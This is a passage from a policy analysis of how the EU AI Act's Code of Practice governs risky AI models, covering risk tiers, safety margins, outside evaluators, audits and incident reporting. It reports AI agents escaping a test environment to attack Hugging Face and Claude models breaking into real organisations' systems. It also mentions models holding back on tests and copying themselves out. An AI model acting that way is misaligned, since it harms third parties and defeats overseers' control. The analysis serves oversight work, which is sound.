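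More than half the questions touched on a model's tendency to state falsehoods. Only 31 concerned offensive hacking, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, and five concerned autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. The capability with the most questions, 9,502, was handling images, sound and other media. That count was misleading because most of the questions only described such material in text.

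The zeros are believable, since exam questions are poorly suited to testing whether a program can copy itself to another computer. But the validation is weaker than the agreement scores suggest. If the judge's count of 31 hacking questions is right, a sample of 597 would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of including any, so the scores are almost no evidence of how well the judge recognises the rarest and most important categories.

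The paper's total for harmful manipulation is also generous. It puts the benchmarks' coverage of this risk at 88.2 percent, mostly because it counts questions about false statements and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, confidential tests by outside organisations, and SecureBio, a test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to the study's survey. They also omit one of the Code's fourteen capabilities, the one on serious infringement of fundamental rights. The study is good evidence that a company can't meet Article 55 by reporting scores on well-known general benchmarks, but it only weakly supports the claim that companies have no suitable tests.

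METR's draft supports the second half of that judgement. It lists public tests for several of the apparent gaps, including RepliBench for self-copying, RE-Bench for AI research, and Cybench for hacking. It also warns that benchmark scores have no clear relationship to the ability to cause harm in the world. Better coverage would therefore help a company notice a dangerous ability, but the company would still have to argue what the test result implies about harm in a real setting such as a hospital.

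### Turning results into risk tiers

The framework must define risk tiers before the results come in. For the four specified risks, each tier must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though the company may add other factors. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. The company must also estimate when its model will next reach a higher tier, which gives it and the AI Office some time to prepare.

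The November 2025 version of METR's draft contains these examples.

| Tier | The model reaches it when | Before wider release, the developer must |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence, tier 1 | It solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert 8 hours | Check the identity of users who want advanced hacking help, monitor for crime, and train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Cyber offence, tier 2 | It does the same for 40-hour challenges | Give these capabilities only to closely vetted users, monitor them in real time and limit their use |
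| Chemical and biological weapons | Its guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people | Add strong refusals and filters, and confirm that thousands of hours of attacks find no general way past them |
| AI research | It completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least 40 hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed | Monitor how outside users apply it to AI development; before internal use, obtain outside approval of a safety argument |
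| Harmful manipulation | Left blank | Monitor use, filter outputs and ban manipulative applications |

The tiers for hacking and AI research are measured in hours of expert work, which makes different tasks easier to compare. The weapons tier can't be tested directly, so METR presumes that a model has reached it if the model does as well on biology benchmarks as models, such as Claude Opus 4, whose developers had already taken special precautions.

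The blank cell is a more serious problem than it looks, because manipulation is one of the four risks for which the Code requires measurable tiers. A signatory can't use other criteria instead. METR listed two studies of persuasion and a set of sensible safeguards, but gave no level at which the safeguards become necessary. A real company must specify one, and it may well choose a number that is easy to measure, even if that number has little to do with damage to an election.

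### A release decision based on ten attempts

Suppose Larkmoor has adopted METR's two cyber tiers, and its new model has clearly reached the first. To check for the second, the company builds a simulated corporate network that an expert would need about 40 hours to take over. The model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, which is below the 50 percent limit, so a hurried manager might conclude that the first tier's safeguards are enough.

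Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of success rates that would fit such a result. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the ends of the interval are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or roughly 11 to 60 percent, so the model's true success rate could easily be above the limit.

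The Code requires a safety margin that covers more than chance variation in test results. The company must consider that its testers may have failed to get the model's best performance, that the model may improve after the assessment, and that attackers may get past the safeguards. Suppose Larkmoor's records show that better tools and prompts discovered after release raised earlier models' success rates by as much as 15 percentage points. Larkmoor could add 15 points to the upper end of the interval.

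| Result | 95% interval | Upper end plus 15 points | Against the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | 75% | Over, even when the margin covers only luck |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% | 55% | Under if the margin covers only luck, over with the extra 15 points |
| 150 of 500 | 26% to 34% | 49% | Under in both cases |

The observed rate is 30 percent in all three rows, so a company that looked only at that rate would make the same decision each time. With the full margin, Larkmoor must treat the model as tier 2 unless it runs several hundred attempts and the rate stays at 30 percent. This gives a company that wants to avoid the stricter safeguards a reason to measure more carefully.

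The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. It also covers only one simulated network, so five hundred attempts on that network could still give a wrong idea of how the model would do on others. The 15-point allowance comes from Larkmoor's own records, and an allowance of 5 points would have let the model pass after a hundred attempts. The Code requires a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk", with the details in the model report, but it doesn't prescribe a number or a formula.

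A success rate below 50 percent can still lead to harm because an attacker can try again. Five independent attempts, each with a 30 percent chance of success, give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. The limit is a convenient marker for when to add safeguards, and Larkmoor would still need the first tier's safeguards if its model stayed below the second tier.

### Safeguards on the model, and who may use it

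Reaching a tier doesn't in itself prohibit release, but Larkmoor has to put the right safeguards in place and then assess the risk again. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, remove dangerous material from the training data, or watch for suspicious use and ban the people responsible. Under the Code, the company chooses which safeguards to use, but they must hold up against people who try to defeat them, whether through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules, or by retraining the model to remove its refusals.

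The company must test the safeguards as well as the model. The more its decision relies on a particular filter, the more thoroughly it must attack that filter. In its report, the company compares the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do, so the AI Office can see how much depends on the safeguards.

The Code encourages precise methods that reduce risk while keeping a model's beneficial uses. Blocking every question about hacking would be simple, but it would also stop the hospital's own security staff from using the model to find weak points. With staged access, a more precise method, Larkmoor could first let a small group of vetted security teams use the full model, then widen access as it learns how people behave. METR suggests that a service could pass hacking requests from unverified users to a weaker model. An ordinary customer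 would still get help with a spreadsheet, and a hospital's security team could apply for full access.

These methods work only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the model's weights (its parameters), anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing, and the company can't take the copies back. The Code doesn't forbid open-weight release, but the company's safeguards have to suit the way it plans to distribute the model. METR's draft sets a default against publishing the weights at the second cyber tier and rules it out at the weapons tier.

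### Keeping the weights from being stolen

Someone who stole the weights could also run the model without the company's filters, so security is part of the same problem. The signatory must define a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with strong attack tools but no existing access to the company.

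To meet the goal, the company keeps a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypts the weights, restricts access to them and reviews that access at least every six months. It checks the backgrounds of employees who may handle unreleased weights. It also runs the model in isolated environments to reduce the chance that the model copies itself out, since the Code's definition of an insider threat includes AI models. A company may replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same purpose, but it has to explain why the replacements do so.

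The Code's minimum doesn't name foreign intelligence services, although a company must include any other attackers it expects. METR's second cyber tier goes further, requiring protection against sophisticated state-backed attackers, as defined by the research organisation RAND. That seems the better goal for a model that could run a multi-day attack, because a government would have good reason to want it. Such protection would be expensive, though, and a company might find it hard to tell whether it had succeeded.

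The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little. It also ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

### The duty to hold a model back

A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only after it has judged the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, while it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must also do this when it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so if each version of Larkmoor's model has come closer to the limit, the company can't wait for a failed test before it acts.

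As written, this is one of the strongest commitments in the Code because it covers development and internal use as well as sales. A company that discovers partway through training that its security is too weak for the model must fix the security before continuing. This part is harder to enforce because it is legally unclear whether the Act applies to a model before release. Recall also has a practical limit, because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't retrieve copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

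The commitment also depends on the company reaching an unwelcome conclusion about its own product, perhaps weeks before a launch it has promised to investors, so it matters who inside the company gets to make that judgment.

### Who inside the company can object

The Code separates four responsibilities. A company can show that it has assigned them properly by following a standard arrangement, with some simplifications for smaller firms. A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees the process. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and may not also be in charge of research or products. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, gives the board an opinion on whether the process works.

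At Larkmoor, the head of product would be responsible for fixing a hacking risk. The chief risk officer, who would not be responsible for the launch, would check the test results. If the two disagreed, the board committee would hear about it from someone who isn't selling the model. The arrangement resembles the independent inspection unit in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, though it lacks their requirement that the head of the unit tell the public agency when management overrules the unit.

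The board must ensure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. Computing power is easy to overlook, but testing a long attack five hundred times may require chips that the product team also wants.

The company must also promote what the Code calls a healthy risk culture. Possible signs include staff who feel able to challenge decisions, anonymous surveys confirming that they do, and no retaliation against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. This goes somewhat beyond the reference to EU whistleblowing law that Soder and Prović describe. But the signs are only examples, so a company that ignored one could say it had promoted a healthy culture in other ways.

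### What goes into the model report

The model report contains the evidence and a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. It also lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Larkmoor would have to write, for example, that its conclusion no longer holds if someone finds a reliable way past its filters. That makes it harder for the company to claim later that a known weakness came as a surprise.

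The company describes the model, the tests and how it scored them, every result relevant to the risk, the safeguards and their limitations, and how it decided to proceed. It includes reports by external evaluators or explains why it had none. It outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

For each relevant test, the company attaches at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection stops a company from sending only flattering examples, but if the model did something alarming in 2 percent of its attempts, five samples would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one. The company must separately send any example that materially affects its understanding of the risk. The AI Office can also ask for a much larger sample, which would be wise whenever a decision is close.

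The company sends the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends its main justification without delay. The company doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and its reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it may remove sensitive details.

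### Whether a company can choose a limit it will always meet

A signatory can do all of this correctly and still set its risk limit too high, because the Code lets each signatory choose its own criteria and sets no maximum probability of a disaster. The signatory has to justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't define "acceptable" separately from those criteria.

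METR's draft shows how unsettled the thresholds are. In the August 2025 version, a model reached the AI research tier when it could complete 8-hour projects half the time. Three months later, METR raised this to 40 hours and asked for stronger protection of the weights. The change may well have been reasonable, and both versions seem compatible with the Code, but a model that could complete 20-hour projects half the time would have triggered the safeguards only under the August version.

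A limit stated as a probability can still allow a lot of risk. METR quotes an example from another risk framework, in which the overall limit is a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the chance stayed at 10 percent and each year were independent, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be about 65 percent. Because the limit is a number, an outsider can do this calculation and object, which is impossible when a company promises only to keep risk "low".

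If Larkmoor set its second cyber tier at 95 percent reliability instead of 50 percent, its model would stay below the limit after ten attempts, even with the full margin. But the Code requires Larkmoor to justify the number in a framework that the AI Office can read without redactions. Larkmoor must also record any later change with reasons, so it can't quietly raise the limit after seeing the score. And it would have to explain why a model that takes over a network nine times out of ten needs no further safeguards, which would be hard to do credibly.

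The Office can also compare Larkmoor with its rivals. The Code defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to handle the risk, and says signatories should go beyond this where the state of the art is more advanced. If every other company uses 50 percent, Larkmoor's 95 percent will stand out. The comparison is less helpful if all the companies loosen their limits together, since their shared practice would then support the weaker limit. Independent research could still show that the limit was too high, because the Code's definition of the state of the art includes research as well as industry practice.

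The objection is therefore partly right. The Code makes a careless or hidden decision difficult and gives the AI Office the material to challenge a bad one, but it leaves the first choice of limit to the company. The company's freedom in practice depends on the risk. For hacking, companies can measure success on realistic tasks, so an unusual limit is easy to notice. For manipulation, where even METR left the tier blank, the Office has little to compare a company's number with, so almost any limit could look reasonable.

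## Checking the company's account from outside

Larkmoor's model report to the AI Office could describe the company's hacking tests fully and carefully and still be wrong. The testers may have used poor tools, or a team may have run fifty attempts and recorded five hundred. An outsider could discover such problems by retesting the model or inspecting the company's records. Otherwise, they may be discovered only through an accident or an employee who chooses to disclose them.

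### When the Code requires an outside evaluator

A signatory that carries out a full risk assessment must normally have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model. Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the Code's safety chapter, define an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the company for money, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. The evaluator must also have significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and sound information security. Larkmoor may need several evaluators for one model, because expertise in hacking is little help in assessing risks from pathogens.

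There are two exemptions. One covers a model that the company can show to be no more dangerous than an older one. The other applies when the company can't find a qualified evaluator, provided it started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then treat the missing test as an extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A company can easily abuse the exemption for a failed search because it writes the call for evaluators itself. If Larkmoor offers little access, sets a tight deadline and requires strict secrecy, good evaluators may decline, and Larkmoor can then report that it found nobody. The model report has to justify the exemption, and the AI Office should also ask to see the terms Larkmoor offered. But evaluators could also be genuinely scarce. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*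 (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, that the largest AI companies all want to work with at once.

A company that plans badly could also run out of time. The call and the tests each take twenty business days, or eight weeks in total, so Larkmoor should publish its call by early April for a release on 1 June 2028.

The duties of a company that hasn't signed the Code are less clear. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told reporters in Lisbon on 9 November 2026 that the AI Act obliges the provider of a very capable model to have outside experts test it, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The Act's wording is weaker, as Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation and the preamble mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". A non-signatory such as Meta could therefore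 argue that good internal tests are enough, though this will be harder to argue if all its rivals use outside testers.

### What evaluators need from the company

An evaluator who gets only the public version of a model can learn little more about it than a well-informed customer can. The Code therefore entitles external evaluators to the same kind of access, information, time and computing power as the company's own testers. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal signals, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. If Larkmoor's model fails a break-in task, the chain of thought may show whether the model lacked the skill or recognised the test and held back.

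Companies worry that an outside evaluator will leak their methods or an unreleased model, while evaluators worry that a company will see their test questions and train the model on them, making the next result meaningless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of giving outsiders access neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular. The Code prohibits companies from storing or analysing an evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission, but the tests often run on the company's own computers, where the evaluator can't easily check whether the company complies. The evaluator METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who may see each, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

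Outside testing continues after release. Unless the model qualifies as no more dangerous than an older one, a signatory must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, and to a version of it with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing them. It also promises not to sue them or cut off their access for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. It normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

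Evaluators who test a model before release have weaker protection. The Code lets them control the publication of their findings, but only within existing confidentiality obligations, which the contract sets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company that defines "confidential" broadly enough could keep most of an unwelcome report private, though the AI Office should still receive it with the model report.

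### What an outside test can establish

Even a well-run external test has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who was one of the Code's vice-chairs, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a system of many agents. "It's a mess," she said. This is discouraging because hundreds of agents took part in the most serious incident of 2026.

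An external test is therefore better at confirming a company's measurement than its conclusion about harm. An outsider can also examine the conclusion by reading the company's argument and asking whether the evidence supports it. METR did this for the section on AI systems that automate research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

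The review found a weakness that no hacking or biology test would have revealed, though Anthropic's conclusion may still have been right. An outside reviewer can do this kind of review without running the model. The AI Office could commission such reviews for the model reports it finds least convincing.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An ordinary evaluator sees a nearly finished model for a few weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring "embedded" evaluators into the company, with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, talk to staff and study how the company makes decisions. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

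The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", but people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said the Reuters account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

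METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, is a workable precedent for checking companies' accounts from outside. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report.

Anthropic agreed to something similar later in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what Anthropic removed. Newer partners such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, start with less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

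OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may receive source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, depending on the task. Apollo Research has the largest assignment with published terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

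| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model evaluation and attempts to defeat safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work and has other business with Accenture |
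| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
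| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour than the one it will carry out. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so later phases may be broader. For now, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearly closer to what both companies pledged.

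Both arrangements are voluntary, and each company chose its own evaluators. An auditor's job is to examine whether a company follows its own safety commitments, and Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four projects at OpenAI does this.

### Auditing what the company did

An evaluator tests what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether the company did what the law or its own framework requires. Larkmoor, for example, promised five hundred attempts at each hacking task and ran fifty. An evaluator who repeated the test might get a similar success rate and miss the shortfall. An auditor who read the computing logs would notice it quickly, but if Larkmoor had run all five hundred, the auditor might have certified them even if the tasks were hopelessly outdated. Larkmoor needs both checks, and they require different skills.

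People often confuse outside testing with auditing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's tests of two early models, GPT-4 and Claude, should not be considered audits. It describes them as informal pilots or research collaborations, carried out under confidentiality agreements, that provided no meaningful oversight. When a company's safety report lists outside testers, readers can't tell from the list whether anyone checked the company's conduct.

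An auditor also has to be willing to give bad news. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, which it audited while earning millions from it in consulting fees. They write that an AI assessor could end up in a similar position if it depends on one company for most of its contracts, or if its staff still own shares in an AI company where they used to work or hope for a job at one later.

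Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation of it, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation fee, but an unfavourable report could put the rest of the partnership at risk.

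METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment for its risk assessments, though its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that companies have given it access to their models and free tokens for using them. A non-profit that takes no fees still can't do its work if a company withdraws that access. To be independent, an assessor therefore needs both rules about fees and a right of access that the company can't revoke after a bad report.

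### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have tested a remedy for this conflict of interest in another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half, selected at random, stayed under the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

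Under the existing system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (about a fifth of the typical spread between readings). The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

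Larkmoor would have the same influence over an auditor as the factories did, because it would choose and pay the auditor. The annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 has this weakness despite its ban on fees that depend on the result. It would help if developers paid into a central pool in proportion to their size and a public body hired the auditors.

Re-checking may work even better for AI than it did for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest measurements can differ. With AI, an official can run the same version of a model on the same tasks with the same tools. The results would still vary a little by chance, but a large difference would need explaining. If an auditor falsifies five test results and an official re-checks a random fifth of all the results in the audit, the chance of catching at least one falsified result is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67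 percent, which should discourage falsification by auditors who want to stay in business.

Assigning auditors at random is harder to copy, because few firms can test an advanced model or understand how a developer trains one, whereas many could measure what comes out of a chimney. If only three auditors are qualified, each will audit the same developers repeatedly, and a developer will worry about sharing secrets with a firm that audits its rival the following month. A public body could still choose the auditor, even if the choice isn't random.

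The largest difference is that auditors in Gujarat could measure against a numerical limit the state had set for each pollutant, while Larkmoor's auditor would often have only Larkmoor's own framework. The factories also had a regulator that could punish them once it knew the true readings. Reforming audits would make the information about AI companies more reliable, but someone would still need to set adequate limits and act when a company exceeds them.

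### What counts as a serious incident

Evaluators and auditors mostly look for trouble before it happens. When something has already gone wrong, a provider of a systemic-risk model has to track the incident and report it to the AI Office. The Code doesn't define "serious incident" itself and instead adopts the definition in Article 3 of the AI Act. Under that article, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

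- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in at another company's computers isn't expressly on this list. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches when it sets the reporting deadlines, and the Commission's guidelines also treat them as reportable. A non-signatory might still argue that an intrusion which did little lasting damage falls outside the Act's definition.

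| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response, but a full analysis of the cause can come later. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Under the Code, reporting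 an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should slightly ease company lawyers' concerns about reporting promptly.

Suppose a hospital tells Larkmoor on a Monday that criminals used the company's model to steal patient records. If the hospital's evidence is plausible, Larkmoor has until Saturday to report the theft to the AI Office, even if its engineers need another month to work out how the criminals got past the filters.

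### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. California's attorney general, who has since sued OpenAI, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and *Fortune*'s coverage of the case date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI announced the incident the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

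If the Code's five-day deadline applied and OpenAI had no earlier reason to suspect its own agents, its first report was due by 25 July, fourteen days after the attack began. A company could therefore meet the deadline and still leave the AI Office uninformed for most of the time when a warning would be useful.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that month that three organisations were affected and that the tests dated back to April. The earliest tests took place at least three months before the disclosure, but Anthropic didn't necessarily report late, because the reporting deadline depends on when it found out. This is a weakness in the rule, since a company that monitors its agents poorly has longer to report. The AI Office would have to pursue the poor monitoring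 as a separate failure.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed incidents of rogue behaviour weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. California's lawsuit cites 80 known incidents at OpenAI. OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that OpenAI has made extensive efforts to be open about it.

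At her Lisbon briefing in November, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, but said the Commission didn't have a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* also quotes her as saying that companies themselves sometimes seem unaware of what their agents are doing. The Commission had therefore asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and how many had happened in Europe.

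Her statement doesn't prove that either company broke the reporting rules. Some incidents may have been too minor to count as serious, and the companies may not have noticed others. It is also disputed whether the Act covers models that are being tested. But if the Commission has to ask for the number of incidents more than three months after the first disclosures, the reports so far can't have given it a reliable count.

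A broader duty to report near misses would help. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company may have to reassess its model after a near miss, but it doesn't have to report each one separately. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing misbehaviour and promised to err on the side of openness "even when significance is uncertain". That is a better rule than waiting for serious harm, although OpenAI can change it at any time. A short monthly list of near misses would give the AI Office a running count without requiring a full investigation of each one.

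Someone outside the company may also need to investigate. METR published its own study of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and has since begun to look into Anthropic's incidents. In a post of 28 July, METR set out the questions an investigation like this should answer and the access it might require. METR's approach is to read the agents' transcripts, interview employees and study the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. A company can examine the same evidence for its own incident report, but it has an obvious interest in finding that the cause was narrow and easily fixed.

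### Complaints and whistleblowers

Other people may know about a problem that no evaluator has found and no company has reported. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels the AI Office has opened for them to report it.

Any person or organisation can use the general complaints tool, but it covers AI systems and excludes the duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55. Users must identify themselves, but the AI Office handles complaints confidentially. It may pass them to a national authority.

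Downstream providers can complain about those model duties through their own channel. A company that built a medical chatbot on Larkmoor's model could complain that Larkmoor had withheld technical documentation or failed to assess the model's risks. The company has to explain why it counts as a downstream provider, give reasons for its suspicion and sign the form, so Larkmoor may be able to guess who complained. A small company that relies on Larkmoor for its only product may decide not to complain.

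The third channel is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers and contractors. They can write in any EU language through a secure inbox and answer the AI Office's follow-up questions while remaining anonymous.

These rules leave out some people who might have useful evidence. A university researcher who finds that Larkmoor's model evades its safeguards has no formal way to complain about a breach of Article 55. Neither does a hospital attacked with the model's help, unless it is a downstream provider. Either could still write to the AI Office or to Larkmoor, and the Code requires signatories to make it easier for outsiders to report serious incidents. But a letter doesn't come with a reference number or a defined procedure. Opening the downstream channel to anyone with specific evidence would be a simple improvement, though the AI Office would need staff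 to sort through the extra complaints.

The whistleblower tool protects its users mainly by keeping them anonymous, but if only four people at Larkmoor knew about the fifty attempts, managers could probably work out who had reported them. An engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on the EU's whistleblowing directive for protection either.

Employees who talk to evaluators are in an even more uncertain position. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

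The Code does little to protect employees who talk to outside evaluators. Its example of good practice on retaliation concerns people who give information to the authorities, not to evaluators such as METR and Apollo. Yet an embedded evaluator depends on staff who will explain what a log means or mention a test that nobody wrote up. The AI Office could ask signatories to let employees speak privately to approved evaluators about safety without fear of dismissal. METR has already proposed private staff interviews as a condition of embedded work.

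## Investigating, ordering changes and fining

Suppose an engineer at Larkmoor uses the AI Office's anonymous inbox to report that her team ran fifty attempts at each hacking task after promising five hundred. The Commission could respond with anything from a phone call to an order to withdraw the model from the EU market. Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act contain most of its powers, and Article 101 covers fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds the procedure for evaluating models and imposing fines.

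*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the main powers as designed to escalate step by step. But the Commission can skip many of the steps, and some exist only to prepare for others.

| Step | What triggers it | Can the Commission skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | Any question about compliance | Yes |
| Expert alert (Article 90) | Most of the Scientific Panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks a model carries systemic risk | Yes |
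| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs documents or answers to assess compliance | Yes, unless it wants to evaluate the model for compliance |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The answers were insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | Yes, unless it wants to order measures that reduce a risk |
| Structured dialogue | The AI Office chooses to hold one | Yes |
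| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The provider offers to reduce a systemic risk | Yes |
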